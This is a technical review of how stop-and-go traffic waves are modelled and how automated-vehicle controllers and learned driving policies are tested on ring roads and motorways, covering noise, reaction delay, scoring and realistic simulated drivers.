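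Even noise with a fixed memory is a simplification. Zhang (2025) notes in the seminar slides *Stochastic Modeling and Simulations of Car-Following Behaviors* that drivers have little choice when the car ahead brakes but a lot when it speeds up. *When Context Is Not Enough* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a neural network to set the size and memory of the noise from the current gap and speeds. According to the slides, the learned noise was larger in free or steady driving and smaller in safety-critical moments, and its memory was shorter during abrupt changes. On German motorway recordings, this gave lower simulation errors than noise with fixed settings. White noise of constant Q, by contrast, disturbs emergency braking as much as relaxed cruising.

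White noise is still the usual starting point. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) fits the IDM with independent noise as its baseline, then uses correlated noise to check whether the results depend on that choice.

### Reaction delay and perception error

Waves are also affected by a driver's *reaction delay*, which makes the driver respond to the gap and speeds as they were a moment ago. Unlike noise, the delay is not random, so two drivers with the same delay behave identically in the same situation. The delay causes waves by making traffic less stable, because a driver who brakes late has to brake harder, and the next driver sees a larger disturbance. *Noise-induced stop-and-go dynamics* (Korbmacher and Tordeux, 2025) gives a rule for models in which drivers adjust towards an ideal speed for their gap. Traffic becomes unstable when the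 response time is more than half the time gap, so drivers following at one second have to respond within half a second to keep traffic stable.

Even with no reaction delay, traffic of IDM drivers on the 22-car ring is unstable, and a single wave grows by 2% per second. If the drivers reacted to everything half a second late and did not anticipate, that wave would grow by 3.4% per second. A pattern of two waves, which dies away without a delay, would grow by about 5% per second. A delay can therefore change the number of waves the automated vehicle meets as well as their strength. Moderate noise, by contrast, mostly affects when waves start.

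The noise and the reaction delay also have different time scales. Korbmacher and Tordeux cite estimates for pedestrians walking in single file, where the noise had a memory of about 5 seconds, ten times the reaction time. Lengthening the reaction delay in a simulation would therefore be the wrong way to represent slow drifts in attention.

*Perception error* is noise in what the driver sees. Korbmacher and colleagues added a random error to each driver's estimate of the gap and otherwise used the same model as Dufour and colleagues, which is stable without noise. In a copy of the 2008 ring experiment, errors with a standard deviation above about 2.6 m, or 35% of the average gap, produced a wave, which took about two minutes to form at 2.8 m. The average speed dropped by about 15%. Above 4.5 m, the waves disappeared.

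These errors are not realistic as human perception, because the simulation redraws them 100 times a second and people's judgement of a distance does not jump around like that. Korbmacher and colleagues acknowledge that errors should persist, and repeated the experiment with errors that had a memory of 5 seconds. Waves then required a noise level equivalent to a typical error of about 10 m, which is more than the average gap of 7.5 m. The experiment shows that perception error can in principle cause jams in a stable model, but not that people's errors are large enough to do so.

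The driver model converts a perception error into a change in acceleration, and the size of that change depends on the situation. Misjudging the gap by a metre changes an IDM driver's acceleration much more at a gap of 7 m than at 50 m, whereas white acceleration noise has the same strength at both gaps.

The way to remove a wave also depends on its cause. Korbmacher and colleagues found that waves caused by perception error disappeared when drivers responded 20% more strongly or accelerated by an extra 0.2 m/s². In preliminary simulations, the same changes did not remove waves caused by a delay. They changed all 22 drivers, so the result is little evidence of what one automated vehicle can do. But it suggests that testing with only one kind of driver imperfection is risky, because a policy that learns to smooth waves caused by noise may do nothing for waves caused by slow reactions.

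### What noise does for a test

Noise starts the waves on a ring of identical drivers. Wu and colleagues space their 22 cars evenly and start them all from rest. Without noise, every driver would see the same gap and choose the same acceleration at every step, so the cars would stay evenly spaced apart from rounding errors. The ring would be unstable but have nothing to amplify, and a policy would have no wave to remove. The strength of the noise also determines whether a wave has formed by the time the policy takes over, so it's worth checking the all-human traffic at that moment instead of relying on the length of the warm-up.

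Noise also stops a policy from memorising the traffic. In a simulation with no randomness and a fixed starting position, the wave reaches the automated vehicle at the same second in every run. A policy with memory could learn to brake at, say, second 90 and score well without learning to respond to the car ahead. Random accelerations put the wave in a different place each time. Wu and colleagues also vary the ring's length from 220 to 270 m during training. This changes the density and the steady speed, which noise alone does not change.

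Researchers sometimes also add noise to the automated vehicle's policy. Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018) trained two policies for automated vehicles leading others onto a roundabout, one with random errors in its observations and actions and one without, and then moved from simulation to a scaled-down model city. These errors represent inaccuracies in the automated vehicle's own sensors and controls, whereas noise in a human driver's acceleration represents unsteady driving. A test can include either or both.

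Noise also makes a policy's score vary with the random seed. A policy that usually removes the wave but occasionally makes it worse will look fine in most single runs. Treiber and Kesting ran ten simulations for each setting, and Dufour and colleagues ran 100 for each noise level when measuring how uneven the gaps were.

Noise also limits the best possible score. Uniform flow at 4.82 m/s requires every driver to hold that speed exactly, but with Q = 0.2, even the speed of the driver directly behind a perfectly steady automated vehicle varies by about 0.34 m/s. A score that penalises any acceleration across the ring will therefore never reach its ideal value, and it will fall as Q rises even if the policy does not change. The same score under different noise represents different performance, so a paper should state Q, or both the variance of each draw and the time step.

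## How a driving policy is run through the test and scored

Several later studies reuse the ring test that Wu and colleagues built. In this test, an *episode* lasts 300 seconds and advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The IDM drives all 22 cars for the first 75 seconds, and then the policy takes over one of them for the remaining 225. In the runs that Wu and colleagues plot, the policy takes over after 300 seconds instead.

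Wu and colleagues trained two neural networks to choose the automated vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the relative speed. One has no memory and consists of two layers of three units, with 28 parameters in total. The other has five units that carry information from one step to the next, so its output can depend on how the traffic moved earlier.

The *reward*, the number that training tries to increase, is a weighted combination of the average speed of all 22 cars and a penalty for acceleration. Uniform flow is best for both parts, because the cars go as fast as the modelled drivers allow and nobody accelerates. Before the flow becomes uniform, the two parts conflict, because the automated vehicle has to change speed to clear the wave. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward 100 seconds away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Training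 can therefore favour a policy that holds back now for a gain that arrives after the wave has gone round the ring once or twice.

Wu and colleagues trained each network on the equivalent of 2,000 episodes, on rings of 220 to 270 m. They then tested the finished policies on rings from 210 to 290 m and scored them by the average speed of all the cars over the last 100 seconds.

### Two hand-written controllers

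Wu and colleagues compared the networks with two controllers that engineers wrote by hand for the track experiment by Stern and colleagues. FollowerStopper drives at a fixed speed U unless the gap s becomes too short. It divides gaps into four ranges:

| Gap | Commanded speed |
|---|---|
| s ≤ s₁ | 0 |
| s₁ < s ≤ s₂ | v (s − s₁)/(s₂ − s₁) |
| s₂ < s ≤ s₃ | v + (U − v)(s − s₂)/(s₃ − s₂) |
| s > s₃ | U |

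Here v is the speed of the car ahead, capped at U. Each boundary is s_k = s_k⁰ + Δv²/(2d_k), where Δv is the closing speed, or zero if the gap is opening, so the boundaries move outwards when the automated vehicle is closing in. The fixed parts s_k⁰ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 m, and the decelerations d_k are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s². If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the automated vehicle drives at U whenever the gap is above 6 m. If it is closing at 3 m/s, it starts to slow when the gap falls to 15 m.

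FollowerStopper removes waves because it never drives faster than U, however long the gap, which leaves room to absorb changes in speed ahead.

The *proportional-integral controller with saturation* estimates a suitable speed instead of being given one. It takes the average of the automated vehicle's own recent speeds, U, and adds up to 1 m/s if the gap is long:

v_target = U + 1 m/s × min( max( (s − 7)/(30 − 7), 0 ), 1 )

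The limits at 7 and 30 m are the "saturation". If the recent average is 4 m/s and the gap is 18.5 m, halfway between the limits, the target is 4.5 m/s. The controller then blends the target with the speed of the car ahead and with its own previous command:

v_new = β [ α v_target + (1 − α) v_lead ] + (1 − β) v_old

The weights α and β depend on the gap. At short gaps α falls to zero, so the automated vehicle follows the speed of the car ahead rather than the target speed.

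### Results on the ring

On the 260 m ring, both learned policies brought the traffic close to the uniform speed of 4.82 m/s, and the network with memory did so fastest. FollowerStopper also removed the wave, but it held the traffic at 4.15 m/s, the fixed speed U that Wu and colleagues had chosen. They had looked for the highest U that still cleared the wave and found that FollowerStopper often failed at higher settings, even well below 4.82 m/s.

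This is probably because each small increase in U removes a large part of the space that absorbs the wave. At a steady 4.15 m/s, each of the 21 modelled drivers keeps a gap of 6.15 m, which leaves 20.9 m in front of the automated vehicle. At 4.5 m/s only 13.5 m would be left, and at 4.7 m/s only 9.3 m.

The same arithmetic shows what happens to a fixed U of 4.15 m/s at other densities.

| Ring length | Average gap | Uniform speed | Gap ahead of a car holding 4.15 m/s |
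|---|---|---|---|
| 210 m | 4.5 m | 2.5 m/s | cannot hold it |
| 230 m | 5.5 m | 3.5 m/s | cannot hold it |
| 260 m | 6.8 m | 4.8 m/s | 20.9 m |
| 290 m | 8.2 m | 6.2 m/s | 50.9 m |

On any ring shorter than about 245 m, 4.15 m/s is faster than the traffic can circulate, so the fixed speed no longer holds the automated vehicle back. On the 290 m ring, the fixed speed limits all vehicles to two-thirds of the speed they could reach. The simulation results are consistent with the limit on short rings, since both hand-written controllers cleared waves only at the density of the 260 m ring or below. On more crowded rings, traffic with the proportional-integral controller was almost as slow as all-human traffic with waves.

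The learned policies stayed close to the uniform speed at every density, including those outside the training range. The network without memory did almost as well as the one with memory, so three current measurements were enough for this task. Giving a network information about the whole ring didn't help, and it lengthened training from about 6 hours to 24.

This comparison favours the learned policies, because they were trained on a range of densities while the hand-written controllers had settings for one ring. An engineer could have set U separately for each density, although a car on a real road would then need to measure the density. The test densities were also close to the training densities, since the shortest test ring was only 10 m shorter than the shortest training ring. The modelled drivers were the same in training and testing.

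Wu and colleagues also trained policies among drivers with no acceleration noise and found that these policies still removed waves when the test drivers had it. This is encouraging, but the test noise may have been weak, since Flow's code makes it much weaker than the printed values suggest. The training runs also had disturbances of their own, because the policy randomly varies its actions during training to discover what works, and this alone would unsettle traffic on an unstable ring.

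Wu and colleagues tested their policies against only two hand-written controllers, though they write that the policies beat every known one. *The Lord of the Ring Road* (2022) compares ten controllers in Flow, with more than 3,000 simulations and ten runs for each setting. The reinforcement-learning controller improved traffic most consistently across all numbers and arrangements of automated vehicles. For most controllers, it mattered little whether the automated vehicles drove in a block or were spread out among the others. More automated vehicles generally helped, though one of the ten controllers showed the opposite trend.

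### Figure eights and merges

The ring has no intersections, so Wu and colleagues also tested a figure eight, where 14 cars cross their own path at an intersection without traffic lights. Human-driven cars queue there. Automating one car raised the average speed by 57%, and automating all 14 raised it by 150%.

Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, made the figure eight a standard task with published results and added three others: a merge, a grid of traffic lights and a bottleneck where lanes disappear. In the merge task, the automated vehicles have to damp the waves that joining traffic sends back along the road. They trained policies with four algorithms and averaged 40 runs for each result. Augmented random search and evolution strategies try random changes to the policy's neural network and move towards those that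 score well. TRPO and PPO use the simulated driving to estimate which actions to make more likely. The figures below are average speeds in m/s.

| Task | Automated share | All human | Random search | Evolution strategies | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure eight | 1 of 14 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 8.2 | – |
| Figure eight | 7 of 14 | 4.2 | 6.4 | – | 5.6 | – |
| Figure eight | 14 of 14 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 | – |
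| Merge | 10% | 7.4 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Merge | 25% | 7.4 | 11.1 | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| Merge | 33% | 7.4 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 14.1 | 14.5 |

On the merge, automating one vehicle in ten doubled the average speed. But on the figure eight, automating more vehicles slowed the traffic, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found on a similar track. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that a larger automated share does not necessarily improve traffic. The cause is probably the training rather than the traffic. Seven automated vehicles could match the result for one if six of them drove like the human model, so a lower score means that the algorithm failed to find a policy that exists. The merge results also depend on the algorithm, since going from 10% to 25% automated vehicles looks harmful with TRPO and very helpful with evolution strategies.

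### Newer tests on a single lane

In *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, McClain and Bhadani (2025) tested FollowerStopper with and without a half-second reaction delay in the human-driven vehicles. Ten cars start at 5 m/s on a 100 m ring. This is the IDM's steady speed for a 10 m gap, so the simulated cars apparently have no length. When the IDM drove all ten cars, waves formed without the delay and much sooner with it. When FollowerStopper drove one car at a desired speed of 4.75 m/s, no lasting wave formed with or without the delay.

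McClain and Bhadani measured stability with the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which two almost identical starting states drift apart. It is positive if small differences grow and negative if they shrink. For all-human traffic it was 0.08 without the delay and 2.86 with it. With FollowerStopper it was about −0.07 in both cases. The signs match how the simulated traffic behaved, but 2.86 is doubtful because at that rate a disturbance would double every quarter of a second.

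The test is also easier than the one in Flow. FollowerStopper drives from the start, when the traffic is almost perfectly smooth, so it only has to prevent a wave from forming. The other drivers are identical, and their driving has no noise. The result shows that a delay in the other drivers does not by itself make the controller fail when the desired speed suits the traffic density.

In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) trained a policy with a reward based only on its own vehicle's time to collision, gap to the vehicle ahead, jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), speeding and fuel use. During training, the policy followed recorded vehicles from a California motorway. To measure its effect on traffic, the researchers simulated a long line of vehicles behind a leader whose speed varied between 0 and 90 km/h, and estimated the road's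 capacity, the highest flow it can carry.

| Share of learned automated vehicles | Capacity (vehicles per hour) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | – |
| 25% | 1,609 | 0.82% |
| 50% | 1,614 | 1.13% |
| 75% | 1,632 | 2.25% |
| 100% | 1,716 | 7.52% |

Most of the capacity gain comes only when every vehicle is automated. At a 25% share, the gain is 13 vehicles per hour, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one simulated leader, so a difference this small could be chance. The time gap also affects capacity more than automation does. When all vehicles used learned driving policies, capacity was 1,773 vehicles per hour if 60% of them kept a gap of 1 s and 1,508 if 60% kept 2 s. That difference of 265 vehicles per hour is more than twice the gain from automating every vehicle at a fixed gap of 1.5 s.

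*Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) tests a language model, GLM-4-Flash, as a driver. Every half second, the model receives a car's speed, gap and relative speed, with a five-second history, and returns a change in speed and its reasoning. Separate, ordinary code prevents collisions. The track is a 230 m ring with 22 cars, as in the Japanese experiment of 2008. The IDM drivers have unusually short time gaps of 0.3 s and strong acceleration. Without any language-model cars, traffic flowed smoothly at 7.81 m/s. When the language model drove all 22 cars, stop-and-go waves formed and the average speed fell to 5.44 m/s.

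Safety came up throughout the model's reasoning, but the model often made different decisions for cars in nearly the same situation. In one case, two cars slowed by 0.1 m/s while a third, with a slightly shorter gap, sped up by 0.5 m/s. In 107 of the 600 decision rounds in one 300-second run, at least two cars with similar gaps and relative speeds got opposite decisions. Making the model's output less random hardly reduced the waves.

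Jams became more common as the number of language-model cars rose. All three runs with two such cars stayed smooth, but three of ten runs jammed with four, six of eleven with five, and all ten with six. A test with one automated vehicle would probably have missed this problem. Qi and Guan suggest that a language model would disrupt traffic less if it only adjusted the constants of a car-following formula, as in CoMAL, an earlier system run on Flow's ring, figure eight and merge. They have not compared the two arrangements on the same track.

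### Lane changes among drivers of unequal speed

With more than one lane, a policy also has to decide when to pass. Wu and colleagues tested a policy on a two-lane ring with 44 cars, six of them automated. One network controlled the speed and lane of all six. It moved three of them into the other lane, leaving three in each, and avoided waves in both. The average speed was 3.66 m/s, against 3.45 m/s for uniform flow. All the modelled drivers had the same desired speed, so the policy never had to deal with a driver who wanted to go slower.

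Later tests usually vary the drivers. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes a 3 km, three-lane road with 24 vehicles, some of which are automated and try to form platoons. No vehicle enters or leaves, so the automated share stays constant. Each human-driven vehicle has its own IDM constants and desired speed. The desired speeds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, cut off below 18 and above 22 m/s. The cut-offs remove nearly a third of the distribution and reduce the standard deviation to about 1.1 m/s, which is about half the relative spread of SUMO's default drivers. Vehicles therefore have fewer reasons to overtake than they would with the stated deviation.

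*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) adds drivers who cut in. On a two-lane road, the policy trains in medium traffic and then drives in every traffic level from light to heavy. On roads with more lanes, each driver gets a random style from a fixed list. A vehicle in the next lane can also force its way in when the automated vehicle comes within a certain distance, with a set probability and at most once per episode. These cut-ins make the test harder in a way that unequal speeds alone would not, because a driver modelled with MOBIL never moves in front of a vehicle that would have to brake hard.

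*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) compares policies that choose every small movement with policies that choose a whole manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and then carry it out within comfort limits. The tests range from very calm to dense traffic, including densities beyond those in training. At every density, all the learned policies beat a vehicle that followed the IDM and MOBIL. The policy that chose every movement was among the best in dense traffic, but its lane changes varied greatly in length and were often abrupt. The policies that chose whole manoeuvres took about five seconds for nearly every lane change.

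Researchers are also trying language models on multi-lane roads. According to Qi and Guan, a 2023 experiment had GPT-3.5 drive one car in HighwayEnv, a simple motorway simulator, to study how it handled rare situations. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) applies a language model to lane changes that suit an individual driver. The half-second decisions of GLM-4-Flash suggest checking such systems for consistency. If two nearly identical situations can lead to opposite decisions about speed, the same might happen with lanes, and a car that starts a lane change and then abandons it disturbs traffic in both lanes.

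### Scores that disagree

Cars on a single-lane ring cannot overtake, so they all cover almost the same distance over a few minutes. Scoring the automated vehicle's progress therefore gives nearly the same result as scoring the average speed of all the cars. With a second lane, the two scores can differ, because the automated vehicle can gain time by moving into gaps and making other cars brake.

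The average speed of all vehicles has a different weakness on open roads, where vehicles enter and leave. A policy that slows the entrance to a road lets fewer vehicles in, and those already inside may go faster, so the average speed can rise while the road serves fewer people. Vinitsky and colleagues avoid this in their bottleneck task by counting the vehicles that leave per hour.

Speed variation measures how much cars' speeds differ from the average. It falls to almost zero when a wave disappears, whether the cars on the ring then travel at 4.15 m/s or 4.82 m/s. A policy could even improve it by making every car crawl. Fuel consumption does differ between the two speeds. In the fuel model that Kumar and colleagues use, a car burns a fixed amount per second, the idling rate, plus an amount that depends on engine power. Assuming that 92% of the engine's power reaches the wheels, a car holding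 4.15 m/s burns about 9.4 litres per 100 km, and a car holding 4.82 m/s about 8.3. The idling rate accounts for about 86% of the fuel at these speeds, so a slower car burns more per kilometre because it takes longer to cover the distance.

Accelerating also uses more fuel. In the same model, accelerating at 1 m/s² while travelling at 4.82 m/s nearly triples the rate of consumption. Kumar and colleagues found that their policy went 29% further per unit of fuel than the IDM at speeds above 50 km/h, but only 1.9% further below that. They attribute the gain to the IDM's more frequent acceleration at high speed. They compared the policy with the IDM rather than with human drivers because the recorded positions are too imprecise to give reliable accelerations.

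Comfort scores penalise acceleration or jerk, and the penalty's formula can matter as much as its weight. Kumar and colleagues divide the jerk by its largest possible value and raise the result to the power of a quarter, so a jerk of 1% of the maximum receives 32% of the full penalty. This teaches a policy to avoid even slight adjustments, while a squared penalty would mostly discourage violent ones.

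*The Lord of the Ring Road* includes two scores that reveal problems the others miss. The time a controller takes to stabilise the traffic separates a quick policy from one that needs several minutes, and the longest gap it leaves shows how much room other drivers have to cut in. Wu and colleagues noticed shorter gaps in front of the cars run by hand-written controllers than in front of those run by learned ones. At steady speeds the reverse should hold, since FollowerStopper leaves 20.9 m and a car in uniform flow leaves about 6.8 m, so their observation presumably applies to the period when the wave was still clearing. A gap should therefore be reported with the time it was measured.

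### What a fair comparison needs

One or two runs are not enough. In the test with five language-model cars, six of the eleven runs jammed and the other five flowed freely. If those proportions are right, someone who ran the test three times would have about a one in four chance of seeing only jams or only free flow. With ten runs, the chance falls below 1%. The average traffic speed across runs would also be misleading, because no run produced that speed.

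When results vary around one value, more runs let the test detect smaller differences. In the bottleneck task of Vinitsky and colleagues, with no lane changing, all-human traffic averaged 1,023 vehicles per hour (standard deviation 263). With one vehicle in ten automated, the best policy, trained with evolution strategies, averaged 1,360 (standard deviation 200). Over 40 runs each, that improvement is far larger than chance would explain. The difference of 62 vehicles per hour between this policy and the one trained with TRPO could be due to chance, so the data do not show which of the two is better.

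Training is random too, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy one time and a poor one the next. Running one trained policy many times doesn't reveal this variation. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* describes an experiment that accounts for both sources of chance. The researchers trained each motorway policy, which chooses speed and lane, with three different seeds and ran it for 100 episodes against each set of test drivers.

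Every comparison also needs an all-human baseline, and papers have to say which one they used. Wu and colleagues write that their learned policies beat human driving by at least 40% in every setting, but their results table gives a gain of 6.09% for the two-lane ring. The policy's speed of 3.66 m/s is 6.09% above the uniform speed of 3.45 m/s, so the table compares the policy with perfectly smooth traffic, although its caption describes the baseline as traffic without automation. The gain over human traffic with waves would be larger.

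A baseline can also be too weak. The IDM and MOBIL vehicle in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* is deliberately conservative, so it is easier to beat than a well-tuned rule. A fair test would tune the hand-written rule's constants on the same traffic the learned policy trains in. For FollowerStopper, that means choosing the target speed U for each traffic density or adding a rule that estimates it.

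Finally, the test should include densities and drivers that the policy did not encounter in training. New densities are easy to add, and several of the studies do so. New drivers are harder, because changing the random seed changes the drivers' errors but not the kind of driver. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* shows one way to do it. The researchers fitted eight models of human driving to 40 German motorway recordings for training, then refitted them to 20 other recordings for testing. They ran each policy against all eight test models and averaged the rewards.

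The average score can mislead because it depends on which driver models are in the set. Two of the eight choose accelerations at random, and the three neural networks trained on recorded driving crashed in 45 to 63% of cases when the researchers simulated them. The three rule-based models almost never crashed. More than half of each policy's average score therefore comes from traffic that no real motorway contains, and a policy could rank high by avoiding crashes with reckless drivers while doing worse than other policies among ordinary ones. Separate scores for each driver model would show whether that had happened.

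## How results change when the simulated drivers behave more like real ones

Real drivers brake and accelerate harder than the simulated drivers in the usual ring test. In *EnduRL*, Poudel, Li and Heaslip (2023) extracted 172,000 momentary accelerations from camera recordings of vehicles following one another on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Of these, 68% were within 0.5 m/s² of zero, and the rest ranged up to 3 m/s² in either direction. When they simulated the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with its common constants and random noise, 92% of accelerations were within 0.5 m/s² of zero.

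Part of this difference comes from the noise setting. Poudel and colleagues ran their simulations in Flow, whose code makes the noise much weaker than its settings suggest. With steps of 0.1 s, white noise at the typical intensity of Q = 0.2 m²/s³ would by itself put about 72% of accelerations outside the 0.5 m/s² band. Adjusting the noise can therefore produce almost any spread of accelerations, but it would not make the drivers realistic, because white noise does not persist as real drivers' errors do.

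### Motorway disturbances on the ring

Poudel and colleagues kept the IDM but interrupted it with 10 to 30 disturbances per human-driven car every six minutes. For each one, the simulator draws an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² and applies it to the car. It draws the duration from a triangular distribution between the shortest and longest durations in the recordings. The distribution's peak depends on the strength of the acceleration, because strong accelerations on the motorway tended to be short.

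These disturbances are harsher than those in the recordings, so the method is closer to a stress test than to a copy of traffic on Interstate 24. Every strength is equally likely, so only one disturbance in six is within 0.5 m/s² of zero. With 21 human drivers, a new disturbance starts somewhere on the ring about every 0.9 seconds.

The ring had 22 cars at 85 vehicles per km, so it was about 259 m long, almost the same length as in the standard test. Each controller had time to clear the wave before six minutes of disturbances began. The table gives averages over five runs with one controlled car. Time to collision is how long two cars would take to collide at their present speeds, so longer is safer. Required braking is the deceleration needed to avoid that collision, so lower is safer.

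| Controller of the one car | Time to collision (s) | Required braking (m/s²) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all human) | 1.25 | 1.19 | 986 |
| FollowerStopper | 3.52 | 0.80 | 1,214 |
| Proportional-integral | 1.24 | 2.53 | 1,260 |
| Learned policy from Flow | 2.25 | 1.38 | 1,060 |
| EnduRL | 5.07 | 0.54 | 1,272 |

With plain IDM drivers, the older controllers performed about equally well. On a slightly longer ring, FollowerStopper, the proportional-integral controller and the learned policy from Flow each cleared the wave within two minutes and brought the traffic to between 5.20 and 5.33 m/s, close to the uniform speed of about 5.3 m/s. Under the disturbances, their results differed widely. FollowerStopper improved both time to collision and required braking. The proportional-integral controller produced a higher flow than FollowerStopper, but it did not change time to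 collision and more than doubled the required braking. The learned policy raised the flow by only 8% over all-human traffic. Its 1,060 vehicles per hour correspond to an average speed of about 3.5 m/s, compared with about 4.8 m/s for uniform flow at this density.

The all-human figures are for the worst of the 22 cars, while the controller figures are for the single controlled car. This favors the controllers, so the proportional-integral result is worse than it looks, and the improvements by FollowerStopper and EnduRL are probably smaller than they look. The two safety measures also cover only the gap in front of the controlled car, so they would not show whether its braking endangered the driver behind.

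EnduRL's row combines results from two policies. Both use a small neural network that uses the positions and speeds of cars up to 50 m ahead to predict, one second in advance, whether a jam is forming or clearing. The safety figures come from a policy whose reward puts most of the weight on smooth driving, and the flow result comes from one whose reward gives more weight to speed. Neither policy has been shown to achieve both the safety and the flow results.

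A follow-up paper, *CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024), changed how the simulated drivers behave at short gaps, where small errors matter more. When a driver is less than 5 m from the car ahead, a neural network trained on the motorway recordings chooses the disturbance. At longer gaps the disturbance is still drawn at random. Over ten runs of each case, the required braking in all-human traffic was 1.62 m/s² (standard deviation 0.56). FollowerStopper still reduced it, to 0.89 m/s². With the proportional-integral controller it was 1.89 m/s² (standard deviation 0.88), which is too close to the all-human value to call a difference. The evidence that this controller makes braking worse therefore depends on how the simulated drivers behave at short gaps, while FollowerStopper reduced braking under both versions.

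In the follow-up, traffic was also slower with the safety policy, averaging 3.31 m/s during half an hour of disturbances, compared with 3.95 m/s for the efficiency policy and 3.35 m/s for the learned policy from Flow. Before the disturbances began, the Flow policy had kept traffic at 4.88 m/s.

Automating more cars did not always help. *EnduRL* ran copies of the Flow policy in a block of cars, although the policy had been trained with only one automated car. The ring carried 986 vehicles per hour with human drivers alone, 654 with 20% of cars automated, and 280 with 60%.

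*EnduRL* also includes a road that narrows from eight lanes to four and then to two. With 5% of vehicles automated, FollowerStopper raised time to collision on this road from 1.23 to only 1.40 seconds. EnduRL's safety policy reached 4.70 seconds, but this fell to 1.55 when 60% of vehicles were automated. The jam-predicting network was trained without other automated cars on the road, and merging drivers kept disrupting the smooth traffic. Poudel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model lane changes or different types of vehicle, and that they assumed perfect sensing with no delay. Assuming no delay favours policies that rely on reacting quickly to the car ahead.

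### Drivers learned from recordings

Researchers can also replace the driver formula with a neural network instead of adding noise to it. The simplest way to train the network is *behaviour cloning*, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as ordinary supervised learning. The researcher collects pairs of situations and human actions, then adjusts the network until its action in each situation is close to the human one. The driver in *CARL* is a small example, with 801 parameters. It takes the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed, and returns an acceleration.

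*CARL* trains this network to minimise the squared error, which teaches it the average human response. If half of drivers would brake in some situation and half would hold their speed, the network brakes gently, which none of them would do. Cloned drivers also drift, because a small error puts the car in a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this *covariate shift*.

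Other models generate the motion of all vehicles together, so when one car gives way at a junction, the other goes. SMART (2024) works like a language model. It cuts recorded driving into half-second pieces of movement, groups them into a fixed vocabulary, and learns to predict each vehicle's next piece from the map and what every vehicle has done so far. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a version retrained on the nuPlan recordings, with a vocabulary of 1,024 movements. The simulator draws each piece at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same scene can develop differently each time.

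*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic with a *diffusion* model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until plausible paths remain. The model treats past positions as nearly free of noise and future ones as very noisy. When the automated vehicle does something unexpected, its actual position replaces the predicted one and the other vehicles' paths adjust. To save computing time and limit drift, the model drives only the vehicles that interact most with the automated vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and heading. The rest follow their recorded paths.

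*Self-play* needs no recordings. Copies of one network drive all the vehicles and learn by trial and error, with rewards for reaching a destination and penalties for crashing. They meet far more near-misses than any recording contains. However, the reward does not include human habits, so the copies can settle on conventions that work only among themselves, such as crossing a junction with centimetres to spare. A remedy is to clone a network from human data first and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the self-play network departs from it:

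objective = driving reward − λ × (difference from the cloned driver)

Setting λ to 0 gives pure self-play, and a very large λ gives imitation. Values in between should produce drivers who avoid crashes but still behave roughly as people do.

### How researchers score realism

Researchers judge simulated drivers by comparing distributions, because nobody can say exactly what a real driver would have done in a simulated situation. The best-known comparison is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which SMART won in 2024. An entrant receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for all the vehicles. The scorers then take features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, time to collision and distance from the road edge, and calculate how probable the recorded values are, given the spread of the 32 versions. A model scores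 badly if it scatters its futures too widely, or if it always produces the same future and that future isn't exactly right.

This rewards a model for behaving like a human driver among other human drivers. It is a much weaker test of how the model reacts when the policy under test does something no recorded driver did, which is the situation closed-loop tests depend on.

Peng and colleagues evaluated eight-second simulations of difficult nuPlan scenes with several measures, including the variety of paths and the mismatch between simulated and recorded times to collision, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

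| Surrounding traffic | Mismatch in time to collision | Variety of paths | Vehicles leaving the road | Collisions with the automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | – | 0.988 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| IDM | 0.062 | 0.841 | 0% | 2.3% |
| Learned, does not react | 0.062 | 0.979 | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Learned, reacts | 0.015 | 0.987 | 4.8% | 1.5% |

IDM drivers never left the road and rarely hit each other. They kept longer times to collision than real drivers, but hit the automated vehicle more often than the recorded traffic did, because they react only to a vehicle ahead in their own lane. The reactive learned drivers came much closer to the recordings on every measure. However, the recordings are an imperfect standard, because they show cars leaving the road in 4.4% of cases, and some of these probably come from errors in the map or in the recorded positions.

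### Whether the ranking of policies changes

Peng and colleagues tested eight driving policies, called planners, among IDM drivers and again among their learned drivers. They scored the planners with nuPlan's closed-loop metric, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes, IDM | Ordinary scenes, learned | Hard scenes, IDM | Hard scenes, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
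| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rules) | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
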